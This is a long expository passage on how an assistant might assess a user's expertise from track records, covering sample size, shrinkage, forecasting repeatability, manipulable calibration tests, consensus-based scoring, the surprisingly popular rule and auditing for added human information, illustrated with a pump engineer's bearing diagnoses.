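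It takes a long log to tell a good judge from an average one. Say people in this job are right 60% of the time when they say "90% sure", and the assistant wants to know whether this engineer is right 75% of the time. It needs about

n = [ (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

answers, where p₀ is 0.60 and p₁ is 0.75. The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of finding a difference when the engineer is in fact average. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The result is 78 answers, or a year and a half of work for an engineer who makes one such diagnosis a week. If the engineer were right 90% of the time, 17 answers would be enough. If they were right 67.5% of the time, it would take about 325, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

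False alarms, which matter most to the likelihood ratio, are just as hard to measure. If the engineer has judged n sound bearings and never wrongly blamed one, their false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is 45% for five bearings. Even if the engineer catches 90% of failing bearings, the likelihood ratio could then be as low as 2, in which case "90% sure" would raise the assistant's estimate only from 0.30 to 0.46.

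### Shrinking the record towards the average

The assistant can do better by combining the record with what it knows about people in general, or about people in the engineer's job. The officials in Friedman's survey were right 58% of the time when they said "90%", so 60% is a reasonable starting estimate for someone the assistant knows nothing else about. It can treat this as ten imaginary earlier answers, six right and four wrong, which statisticians write as Beta(6, 4). Then

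estimated accuracy = (6 + number right) / (10 + number of answers)

A person who gets eight out of ten right has an adjusted score of 14/20, or 0.70. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage* because it pulls a person's score towards the average, and it pulls short records the most.

| Record | Exact 95% interval | Estimate after shrinkage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 2 | 0.16 to 1.00 | 0.67 |
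| 4 of 5 | 0.28 to 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.56 to 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.78 |

Shrinkage also protects people who start badly. An engineer who gets the first two diagnoses wrong drops to 0.50, not to zero.

The number of imaginary answers, here ten, matters a lot. It should be large if people differ little in accuracy, since an unusual score is then probably luck, and small if they differ a lot. Beta(6, 4) assumes that people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Instead of guessing the number, the assistant could estimate it from data on how consistently people score from one set of questions to the next.

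### How repeatable forecasting skill is

Scoring stated probabilities uses more information than counting right answers, but luck still has a large effect. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows the true chance of every event with one who is always 10 percentage points off. If every event is really a 50% chance, the error worsens the second forecaster's Brier score by an average of only 0.01 per question, while luck typically moves their score on a question by 0.1 in either direction. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400. The same calculation gives 38% after ten questions.

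Nobody knows the true chances in practice, so MacKay also gives a rule for comparing two people. If their stated probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation due to luck in the difference between their average Brier scores is at most δ/√n after n questions. If they typically differ by 10 percentage points, a gap of more than 0.02 after 100 questions is good evidence that one is better. After ten questions, the gap would have to be more than 0.06. MacKay won his department's tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by 0.002, ahead of a colleague who submitted the bookmakers' odds. He concludes that he probably got lucky.

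Still, some people are consistently better than others. *Repeatability* is how strongly people's scores on one set of questions correlate with their scores on another. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected figures from two large competitions to forecast political and economic events. The Good Judgment Project ran for four seasons from 2011, and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition ran for two, in 2018 and 2019.

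| People | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 515 Good Judgment forecasters | Random halves of each person's questions, averaging 21.5 per half | 0.75 |
| 326 volunteers in the Hybrid competition | Two sets of questions from one season | 0.36 |
| 547 paid online workers in the Hybrid competition | Two sets of questions from one season | 0.54 |
| Good Judgment forecasters | Leaderboard ranks in successive seasons | 0.37 and 0.44 |
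| Good Judgment traders in prediction markets | Ranks by earnings in successive seasons | 0.25 and 0.18 |

The studies differ partly in how many questions each person answered. Volunteers in the Hybrid competition averaged about 14 forecasts, or about seven per set, while the paid workers averaged about 55. The studies also differ in timing. Random halves mix questions from the same months, so a forecaster who was working hard at the time looks good in both. Between seasons, people lose interest or change how they work. Market earnings are probably noisier because they depend on prices and stakes as well as accuracy.

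The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of people. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) also compared successive Good Judgment seasons but found a correlation of 0.70. They included only people who answered at least five questions in each season, and they multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they answered. People who answer many questions in one season probably do so in the next, so the 0.70 likely reflects diligence as well as skill.

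### What this means for five questions

The *Spearman-Brown formula*, from exam testing, estimates how repeatability changes with the length of a test. If a record has repeatability r, one that is k times as long has repeatability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A five-question record is 5/21.5, or 0.23, times as long as the halves that gave a correlation of 0.75, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.41. The table's last column converts the correlation into the chance that the better scorer of two randomly picked people also does better on another set of the same length. This conversion uses the same formula as for credentials, which assumes that scores follow bell curves.

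| Questions | Repeatability | Chance that the better scorer does better again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.12 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 70% |
| 21.5 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 50 | 0.87 | 84% |

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that all questions measure the same skill equally well, that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on another, and that the skill doesn't change. Five questions that all depend on whether one supplier shipped a bad batch of bearings are closer to one question than to five. The formula also assumes that people differ in skill as much as those in the original study did. Engineers at one plant probably differ less than the entrants in an open tournament, which would lower the figures. But a pump diagnosis may depend less on luck than an election forecast, which would raise them.

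The assistant can also use repeatability to decide how far to shrink a person's score toward the group's average. If a record has repeatability r, the best simple estimate gives weight r to the person's own score and 1 − r to the group's average. This is equivalent to adding imaginary answers at the group's average to the person's record. The number to add is about 7 for the Good Judgment Project's repeatability of 0.75, about 23 for the paid workers' 0.54, and about 13 for the volunteers' 0.36. A five-question record should therefore get between 18% and 41% of the weight.

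Even a long record is weak evidence about a single claim. In Karvetski and colleagues' data, a forecaster's accuracy in one season correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of each individual forecast in the next. Most of what decides a single outcome is outside the forecaster's control or knowledge. An assistant that relies on the better of two engineers will do well over a year but will still often be wrong about a particular pump on a particular day.

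### Short tests of forecasting skill

Because track records take so long to build, researchers have looked for tests that could stand in for them. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 170 people reasoning tests, such as completing a series of numbers or updating a probability on new evidence, and then had them forecast 15 quantities from economics, politics and entertainment. Scores on the full set of tests, which took about 103 minutes, correlated with forecasting accuracy at about 0.7. For the most efficient tests, which took 17 minutes, the correlation was 0.61. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 forecasting questions, the correlation for the full set was 0.67. The tests were more informative about weak forecasters than about strong ones.

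*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that a one-hour test, partly made up of real forecasting questions, explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy (a correlation of 0.87). Two-thirds of *superforecasters*, the people the Good Judgment Project identified as its most accurate, scored in the top quarter. A strict cut-off there would exclude the other third.

An hour is too long for most conversations, and a user could paste many of the questions into another chatbot. These tests also measure general forecasting ability, and someone who reasons well about probabilities may not know what a worn bearing sounds like.

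Asking for written reasons takes less of the user's time than building a track record. Karvetski and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate more than 55,000 explanations from the Good Judgment Project on sixty features, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying the problem. A score combining these ratings correlated at 0.16 with the accuracy of single forecasts, and predicted it slightly better than the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season did. For a forecaster's accuracy over a whole season, the previous season's accuracy was clearly the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.55 for the score.

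The assistant may learn about as much about whether a particular claim is right from the reasons given for it as from a season of past results. The reasons are mainly useful for spotting weak reasoning, because accuracy rose most steeply across the lowest-scoring third of explanations and levelled off above that. However, people wrote these explanations between 2011 and 2015, before they could ask a chatbot for polished reasons.

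### Carrying a record from one field to another

An engineer with a good record on pumps may ask about a compressor, or about whether the plant should switch suppliers. The best evidence on how far such a record carries over comes from Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, and Atanasov and Himmelstein include its results. Experts' calibration inside their specialty correlated with their calibration outside it at 0.39, and the correlation for discrimination was 0.31. An expert whose calibration was one standard deviation better than average in their own field would be only about 0.4 standard deviations better than average outside it.

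Performance carried over better from short-term to long-term questions, with correlations of 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. In both comparisons, calibration carried over slightly better than discrimination. That makes sense if calibration is partly a habit of speech, since people who exaggerate about pumps may exaggerate about suppliers too. Discrimination depends more on knowing the subject. But the differences are small and could be due to chance.

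These correlations understate how much skill carries over, because luck affects both sets of scores. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two repeatabilities. If both were 0.6, an observed 0.39 would mean the underlying skills correlate at 0.65. The corrected figure helps explain the result, but the assistant has only the noisy record, so it should use the uncorrected 0.39 to predict how the engineer will do on compressors.

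### Records with missing cases

All these calculations assume that the record is a fair sample of what the person said. Records that users describe from memory seldom are. Suppose the engineer is right 60% of the time, and mentions 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. Then 86% of the cases the engineer mentions will be successes. If the engineer mentions only successes, you can't tell from any number of stories how often the engineer is wrong.

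The assistant can partly avoid this by asking about cases that weren't chosen for how they turned out. "What did you find in the last five pumps you opened?" is a better question than "Have you been right about this before?" A log is better still if someone wrote down the diagnosis before opening the pump.

The assistant's own records have gaps too. Some users report back only when they were right, and others only to complain. Suppose the engineer has made ten claims. Five proved right, one proved wrong, and the assistant never learned how the other four turned out. The share of right answers is then between 50% and 90%, before allowing for luck. Counting only the six known cases gives 83%, which is justified only if the unknown cases are like the known ones.

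If the crew opens a pump only when the engineer blames the bearing, the log will include every false alarm but none of the failing bearings that the engineer missed. The log is useful for measuring how often the engineer is right when blaming the bearing, but it can't be used to measure what share of failing bearings the engineer catches.

Users also choose which questions to bring. An engineer who fixes the easy faults alone and asks about the hard ones will look worse to the assistant than to colleagues. A user who wants to look good and asks mainly about things they already know will look better. In both cases, it helps to compare the user's score with the assistant's own on the same questions.

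When an assistant has many users, some will also build up impressive records by luck. Someone who is right 60% of the time has about a 4.6% chance of getting at least nine out of ten. Among 100,000 such users, about 4,600 would have that record, though they would be no better than the rest. Shrinkage corrects for this on average, but an assistant that picks out its best scorers and takes their scores at face value will mostly reward luck.

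### How to pass a calibration test without knowing anything

Luck and missing cases can make a record misleading, and a forecaster can also fake one. An engineer who always states the plant's overall rate of bearing failures is calibrated without knowing anything about a particular pump. In 1998 the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without even knowing the overall rate.

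*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) illustrates the idea with a weak test that only compares a person's average stated probability with the share of claims that proved true. The faker says "50%" first, then "100%" whenever their average has been too low and "0%" whenever it has been too high. The total of the stated probabilities then never differs from the number of true claims by more than one half. After 50 questions, the average is within one percentage point of the share of true claims, regardless of which claims proved true.

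A proper calibration test is harder, because it checks each stated probability separately. Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a small version of the method that passes it. The faker says only "25%" or "75%". The test is that no more than half of the "25%" claims prove true, and at least half of the "75%" claims do. The faker keeps two running tallies:

e = number of "25%" claims that proved true − half the number of "25%" claims

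d = half the number of "75%" claims − number of "75%" claims that proved true

The faker is calibrated when neither tally is above zero. If d is zero or below, the faker says "75%". If d is above zero but e is not, the faker says "25%". If both are above zero, the faker chooses at random, saying "25%" with probability d/(d + e) and "75%" otherwise.

Suppose both tallies are above zero and the next claim proves true. This adds one half to e if the faker said "25%", and subtracts one half from d if the faker said "75%". With these probabilities, the expected rise in e² exceeds the expected fall in d² by one quarter. If the claim proves false, e may fall or d may rise instead, and the average net increase is again one quarter. So e² + d², counting only tallies above zero, grows on average by at most one quarter per question. The tallies therefore grow no faster than about half the square root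 of the number of questions, and shrink towards zero as a share of all the questions. The typical error is at most 0.05 after 100 questions and at most 0.005 after 10,000.

The faker's choice must be random, because someone who could predict the faker's next claim and control the outcomes could make every "25%" claim true and every "75%" claim false.

Foster and Vohra's theorem extends this to finer probabilities. For any margin of error, there is a randomized forecasting method that is almost certain to be calibrated within that margin in the long run, for every possible sequence of outcomes. The method uses only the forecaster's past forecasts and the past outcomes.

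### Why so many tests have this weakness

A shorter proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who picks the outcomes. Suppose the opponent has to choose a plan, which may involve chance, and the forecaster gets to see it. The forecaster can then state the true probabilities and will almost certainly be calibrated. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that it makes no difference who commits first in a finite game of this kind, provided both sides can randomise. So the forecaster must also have a random strategy that does equally well without seeing the plan. Sergiu Hart came up with this proof in 1995, and it is the simplest one, according to Foster and Hart. It shows that the strategy exists but doesn't show how to construct it.

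The same argument works for any test, not just calibration, that a person who states the true probabilities will nearly always pass. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni used it to show that every test that gives its verdict after a finite number of observations has the same weakness. If people who know the true probabilities pass with probability 1 − ε, then people who know nothing can pass with a probability as close to 1 − ε as they like.

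Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that can continue forever but use only the forecasts and outcomes so far, so collecting more data doesn't help. They point out that some tests do resist faking, but these require the forecaster to say in advance what they would predict after every possible run of events, which no engineer could do. The result also assumes that the faker knows which test they face, because no single strategy can pass every test.

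Even a test that compares the forecaster with a benchmark can fail if it only records who did better. Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, describes a simple trick. Suppose the benchmark assigns 50% to each of ten yes-or-no questions, making all 1,024 possible sequences of answers equally likely. The faker picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and spreads its probability evenly over the others. Unless that sequence occurs, the faker wins by having given the actual outcome a higher probability than the benchmark did. This happens 99.9% of the time, but the faker's probability is only about 0.1% higher than the benchmark's. An assistant that looked at the size of this margin would see that the faker had contributed almost nothing.

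### Tests that are harder to fake

The theorems apply only if the test almost never fails someone who states the true probabilities, whatever the world is like. This is a demanding condition, and a test that requires good discrimination breaks it, because it would fail an honest expert on coin tosses who correctly says "50%" every time. An assistant can accept this failure, because an expert who can't tell one case from another is no help with the case at hand.

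Both *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) treat discrimination rather than calibration as the sign of expertise. If the outcomes are coin tosses, the faker's "25%" and "75%" claims will come true about equally often, so discrimination will be close to zero. The faker's Brier score will be about 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from always saying "50%".

Comparing two forecasters also helps. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test based on their reputations can identify which one. The test requires no prior knowledge of the subject and reaches any desired level of certainty in a fixed time. The natural way to compare two forecasters is to check whose forecasts gave the actual outcomes a higher probability. Suppose the engineer said "80%" ten times, the assistant said "50%"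 about the same claims, and eight proved true. The engineer's forecasts gave that result about seven times the probability that the assistant's did. This is some evidence for the engineer, but it would be misleading if neither of them knew much, because the method assumes that one of them is informed.

A test can also use what is already known about the subject. A bearing doesn't fail because of what an engineer said about the previous one, and failure rates don't usually change sharply from week to week. Pomatto shows that if the true probabilities must belong to a suitably restricted set, one can design tests that true experts pass and fakers can't be sure of passing. The best of these tests compare the forecaster with an imaginary observer who starts with an open mind about which member of the set is true and learns from the data by Bayes' rule. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010),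 in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, propose asking experts to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An engineer might say that after three months at a new plant, they could predict the share of failures that bearings will cause over the following year.

An assistant can also put probabilities on the possible situations, instead of guarding against the worst one. *An informational Ponzi-scheme* (Silva, 2020) argues that the pessimistic results come largely from refusing to do this. Its example is someone who claims to know the chance of rain tomorrow. They pass if they give rain a chance of at least 50% and it rains, or a lower chance and it stays dry. In the worst case, the true chance is 50%, and an expert and a faker are equally likely to pass. But if every chance from 0 to 100% is equally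 likely beforehand, the expert passes 75% of the time and the faker only 50%. If the assistant began with even odds that the person was a faker, a failed test should raise that to two-thirds.

Silva's main result is less reassuring, because it describes a faker that no amount of data can expose. People consult this faker because of a reputation for special insight, and they reveal what they know in the process. The faker uses that information to give good advice, which maintains the reputation. Silva was thinking of the oracle at Delphi, whose priests heard from travellers and rulers from many lands.

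An engineer who repeats what the night shift told them is in a similar position. As long as they keep talking to the night shift, their advice is as useful as if they had worked it out alone. If they change shifts, their record stops being a good guide. A user can also ask an assistant a question in one conversation and present the answer as their own judgement in the next. If the assistant credits the user with that answer, it is measuring its own accuracy.

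### When faking matters

Most users have no reason to fake a record. They want the pump to work, and they usually don't know whether or how the assistant keeps score. Faking calibration also takes a long series of questions, and with only ten answers, luck is a much bigger problem. For a typical user, the assistant should worry more about small samples, forgotten failures and missing outcomes than about faking.

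The danger is greater when the user benefits from a good score and knows how the assistant calculates it. A contractor might want the assistant to approve repairs without further checks, or a forecaster might be paid according to calibration. Software could follow the faking method perfectly over thousands of questions. In those cases the assistant, or whoever designs the scoring, should choose the questions, collect every answer before the outcome is known, and give no credit for calibration without discrimination.

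## Judging knowledge when no answer is available to check

All the scores so far compare what a person said with what turned out to be true, but some claims can't be checked for years, or ever. If the engineer says this model of pump will wear out within ten years, the assistant would have to wait ten years to score the claim. Nobody can check a claim that last year's breakdown would have happened even with fresh grease. Researchers have developed ways to judge such answers by comparing them with other people's.

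### Scoring people against the consensus

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) introduced *proxy scoring*, which uses an estimate of the true probability in place of the outcome. The estimate, or proxy, usually comes from the group's average answer.

proxy score = 1 − (stated probability − proxy)²

Higher is better. The rule is proper if the proxy is right on average, even if it is never exactly right. The expected squared gap is then

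(stated probability − true probability)² + variance of the proxy

and people can affect only the first term. Real outcomes add noise too, and often more of it. If an event has a true chance of 50%, its outcome has a variance of 0.25, while a proxy that is typically 10 percentage points off has a variance of only 0.01.

Witkowski and colleagues moved the group's average further from 50%, so that 70% became 84%. A plain average is too close to 50% when people have separate evidence.

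Witkowski and colleagues tested the method on 210 pairs of forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, each with at least 60 questions in common. In each pair, they picked the person with the better proxy score on 30 questions, then checked who had the better real score on 30 others. It was the same person 65% of the time, compared with 71% when they picked by real score instead. Because a real score on 30 questions is a noisy measure of who is better, they also adjusted for that noise. They estimate that the proxy score identified the better forecaster 73% of the time and the real score 82%. With four questions or fewer, the proxy score did slightly better than the real one.

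Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, had people forecast the same events at the same times, which makes their scores easier to compare. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the 175 forecasters predicted 11 events in politics, economics and public health, five times each. Forecasters' scores against the consensus correlated at 0.66 with their accuracy on the same events. Across all possible splits of the events into groups of five and six, consensus scores on one group correlated with accuracy on the other at about 0.43, which is similar to the repeatability of some records built from real outcomes.

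*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* studied 894 people, who made forecasts and also predicted what others would forecast. It found that measures based on other people's forecasts captured forecasting ability more efficiently than scores based on outcomes did.

### The person who alone is right

Consensus scoring has a serious flaw for an assistant looking for private knowledge, because it can penalize people whose knowledge moves their estimates away from the group's. Suppose the engineer has heard the pump grinding and says there is a 90% chance that the bearing is failing. Colleagues who haven't heard the noise put the chance at 30%, and the assistant uses their average as the proxy. The engineer's proxy score is 0.64, while a colleague who says 30% gets a perfect 1. If the crew then finds a failing bearing, the same formula with the real outcome gives the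 engineer 0.99 and the colleague 0.51.

Asking more questions won't fix this if the engineer regularly knows things that colleagues don't. The method works only if the consensus is right on average, and on those questions it isn't. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that Himmelstein and colleagues' scores were slightly better at spotting poor forecasters than strong ones. That makes sense, because someone far from the consensus is usually wrong but occasionally knows more than everyone else.

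An assistant with one user shouldn't use its own estimate as the proxy either, for the same reason it shouldn't grade test questions by its own opinion.

### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a method that can select an answer given by only a minority. People give their own answer and predict what share of others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

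The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because Philadelphia is large and historic, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, since both sides were about equally sure. But those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. So the average predicted share of "yes" votes was higher than the actual share, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

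People who know the right answer can predict the common mistake because they usually know the misleading evidence too. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania also knows that Philadelphia is big and famous, and can see why others would guess it. People who guess Philadelphia because they have never heard of Harrisburg have little reason to expect others to disagree.

Prelec and colleagues model a vote on whether Philadelphia is the capital. In their model, 20 in 21 people would vote yes if it were, and 2 in 3 would vote yes if it weren't. Everyone knows these rates and starts with odds of 7 to 5 that it is the capital. Each person then gets a private hint, which decides their vote.

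A hint towards yes has a likelihood ratio of 20/21 divided by 2/3, or 10/7. It raises the odds of yes from 7/5 to 2, so yes voters are 67% sure of their answer. A hint towards no has a likelihood ratio of 1/21 divided by 1/3, or 1/7. It lowers the odds of yes from 7/5 to 1/5, so no voters are 83% sure of their answer.

To predict the vote, people average the two possible shares of yes votes, 20/21 and 2/3, weighted by how likely they think each is. Yes voters expect 86% to say yes (2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3), and no voters expect 71% (1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3). The average prediction is 81%, but only 67% say yes.

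The same votes and confidence can arise when "yes" is correct, as it is for the question "Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina?" In the model for that question, people start with odds of 2 to 1 against Columbia being the capital, and 2 in 3 say yes if it is, compared with 1 in 6 if it isn't.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share saying yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
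| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share saying yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

No method that uses only votes and confidence could get both questions right, because those figures are identical. Only the predictions differ.

The general proof for yes-or-no questions starts from the fact that an answer gets a larger share of the votes if it is true than if it is false, because people's hints carry some information. Everyone predicts a share between those two, and the true answer actually gets the larger one. So the average prediction for the true answer is too low, unless everyone already votes for it. The rule still works if people consider only the possibility they think more likely. If they find the prediction too hard and say 50%, the result moves towards the majority's answer.

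The proof assumes that people reason well from what they know. If the evidence available to everyone is misleading, the rule may give a false answer, because it picks the answer that best fits that evidence.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Someone who wants a particular answer to win could predict a dishonestly low share for it. Prelec had already published a scoring method in 2004 that discourages this, called the *Bayesian truth serum*. It gives each person a score for their answer and another for their predictions:

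answer score = ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share)

prediction score = −(the sum over the answers of actual share × ln(actual share / that person's prediction))

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. In the Philadelphia model, that mean is 18% for "no" and 81% for "yes". People who vote "no" get 0.62 for their answer and lose almost nothing for their predictions, so they total 0.61. People who vote "yes" get −0.19 for their answer and lose another 0.11 for their predictions, for a total of about −0.31. In a large group, if people think everyone else will answer honestly, they can expect to score highest by answering honestly too.

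The scores identify the people who knew about Harrisburg without anyone supplying the right answer. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom Based on Predicting Opinions* extends the approach to estimate people's expertise from several questions, without assuming that the majority is more likely to be right.

### How well the rule works

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items, where it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items where people also stated their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than votes weighted by confidence. The gain over majority voting was largest for state capitals (48% fewer errors) and smaller for general knowledge (14%).

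The researchers also asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to judge whether 90 artworks were worth more than $30,000. The average professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular rule called a work expensive once about 25% of the panel did, which removed the bias against calling works expensive.

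Forecasts are a harder test of the rule because there may be no group that already knows the answer. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tried it on American football games, the 2018 US elections and basketball games.

| Forecasters | Majority right | Surprisingly popular rule right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Football: all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
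| Football: top scorers on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections: everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections: self-declared experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Elections: top scorers on a knowledge quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball: mostly well-informed fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule helped slightly among people who had shown they knew the subject, but it did worse than the majority among people who only said they knew it. The differences are small, and Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive.

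### Finding hidden experts

People's predictions of others' answers can also indicate how much weight each person deserves. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, weight people by the gap between their own probability and the average they expect from others. The idea is that strong private evidence will have moved a person's probability far from what shared information alone would suggest.

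Suppose the engineer says 90% and expects colleagues to say 30%, while ten colleagues each say 30% and expect others to say 35%. The gap between answer and prediction is 60 points for the engineer and 5 for each colleague, so weighting by the gap gives the engineer's answer twelve times the weight of each colleague's. The simple average of all eleven answers is 35%, but the weighted average is 63%.

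Martinie and colleagues tested this on 459 people and 500 true-or-false science statements from school lessons. After they pushed the weighted average away from 50%, it beat the simple average by about 6 points on a 100-point accuracy scale, and by about 9 on the hardest statements. It gave no significant improvement on a set of basketball forecasts, where there seemed to be no experts among the forecasters. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) presents a version of the surprisingly popular rule that also uses confidence. In their experiments, people who were right more often on similar problems had more influence on the final answer.

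The gap measures how strong people think their evidence is. An engineer who blames the bearing every time and distrusts everyone else's judgment would also say 90% and 30%, and would get the same weight. Such people may be rare enough in a large group not to matter much, but an assistant with one user can't rely on that.

*The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that selects the answer whose supporters better predict what the group thinks. In one example, two people think a statement is false and expect the group to put its probability at 55% on average, while four think it is true and expect 75%. The group's actual average is 60%, which is closer to the first prediction, so the method selects "false". On 50 questions about state capitals, answered by 89 people, the method made two errors.

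Zhang and colleagues also found the link in individual answers, after allowing for differences between people and between questions. When someone's prediction of the group's average was 10 points further off, their own answer was about 8 percentage points more likely to be wrong. *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters* (Helmer, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also reports a strong connection between predicting others accurately and forecasting accurately.

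### What an assistant can do with one user

The surprisingly popular rule can identify a person who is right when most people are wrong, but it compares predictions with an actual vote, which one engineer can't provide. If several mechanics know the pump, the assistant could ask each of them separately, before they confer, for a diagnosis and a guess at what the others will say. In Prelec and colleagues' simulations, the rule did well with small groups, though not perfectly.

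With only one user, the assistant can still ask what most colleagues would say about this pump and why they would be wrong. An engineer with private knowledge should be able to explain both the common view and what it misses. This is the same asymmetry as in the Philadelphia question. None of these studies tested such questions on a person whose peers hadn't also answered, so this approach extrapolates from them.

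A promising answer would be, "Most of them would say the strainer, because low pressure and shaking usually mean that. But they haven't heard it grind with the inlet wide open." The engineer understands the case for the strainer and has named a fact against it that the assistant can weigh. The answer "They'd say the strainer, but they never listen" also predicts that most colleagues would blame the strainer, but it gives no reason to think they're wrong. If the engineer says everyone would blame the bearing, the whole crew may have heard the grinding, or the engineer may not have considered the strainer. Calling one colleague could help settle which.

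The assistant should ask before it mentions the strainer, since otherwise the engineer can just repeat the assistant's view as the common one. The question is also less useful when the majority view is well known. Anyone who rejects a famous medical recommendation can say what most doctors believe, so the assistant should pay more attention to why the person thinks the doctors are wrong.

Nobody has measured how much a good answer should count. Under the assumptions from the test questions, there is an even chance that the engineer can tell failing bearings from sound ones, and the estimate after "90% sure" is 0.50. If 70% of skilled engineers and 20% of unskilled ones would give a good answer, hearing one raises the estimate to 0.65. If the rates are 60% and 40%, the estimate rises only to 0.55. If the answer reveals a new fact, the assistant should avoid counting that fact twice, once directly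 and once as a sign of skill.

### Checking answers against each other

An assistant can also check whether a user's answers are consistent with each other, without knowing outcomes or consulting other people. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that scores on a nine-question test of consistency in probability judgements correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.39, and scores on an 18-question version at 0.50. With a correlation of 0.50, the more consistent of two randomly chosen people would be more accurate about 67% of the time.

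Suppose the engineer says there is a 90% chance that the bearing is failing, and that the housing has an 80% chance of being hot if the bearing is failing and a 10% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of a hot housing should be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%. If the engineer puts it at 30% when asked directly, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, and the assistant can ask which one the engineer would change.

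The explanation should also be consistent. If the engineer says colleagues would miss the fault because they haven't heard the grinding, but earlier said the whole crew complained about the noise, the assistant should ask about the discrepancy. The engineer may be able to resolve it, for example if the crew heard a different noise.

These checks mostly measure care and skill with probabilities, not knowledge of pumps. Another sign is whether people decline to answer questions that nobody could answer. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.46 between forecasting accuracy and a measure based on skipping questions with no correct answer. The assistant doesn't need to ask a trick question to look for this. If the conversation turns to which day the bearing will seize and the engineer says there is no way to know, that is a small reason to trust the rest of what they say.

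## Whether the person adds information, and whether it changes the decision

Suppose the plant's log shows that the assistant has diagnosed more pumps correctly than the engineer has. Before ignoring the engineer, the assistant still needs to know whether the engineer's judgement adds anything to the information it already has. An engineer who often misreads pressure gauges but can hear a failing bearing might have the worse record and still be well worth asking.

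### Less accurate but still informative

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give an example in which an outcome depends on two things, X and U:

outcome = X + U + noise

An algorithm has only X, so its best prediction is X. An expert has both X and U but uses them crudely, counting each as +1 or −1 depending on its sign and adding their own random error. In the simulation, X is spread evenly between −2 and 2 and U between −1 and 1, and both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 1.

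The algorithm's mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Rescaling the expert's predictions to fit the outcomes as closely as possible reduces their error only to 1.92. But the expert is the only source of information about U. If the algorithm removes the part of the expert's answer that comes from X and adds a quarter of the rest to its own prediction, its error falls from 1.33 to 1.21.

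A second expert ignores U and goes only by the sign of X. This expert has nothing to add, but their error is also 2.67, so accuracy can't distinguish the two.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also measures an AI system's value to a doctor by how much it improves on the decisions the doctor would make from what they already know. A system that mostly summarises an X-ray the doctor has already read adds almost nothing, even if it would be very useful to someone else.

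### Testing for added information by swapping judgements

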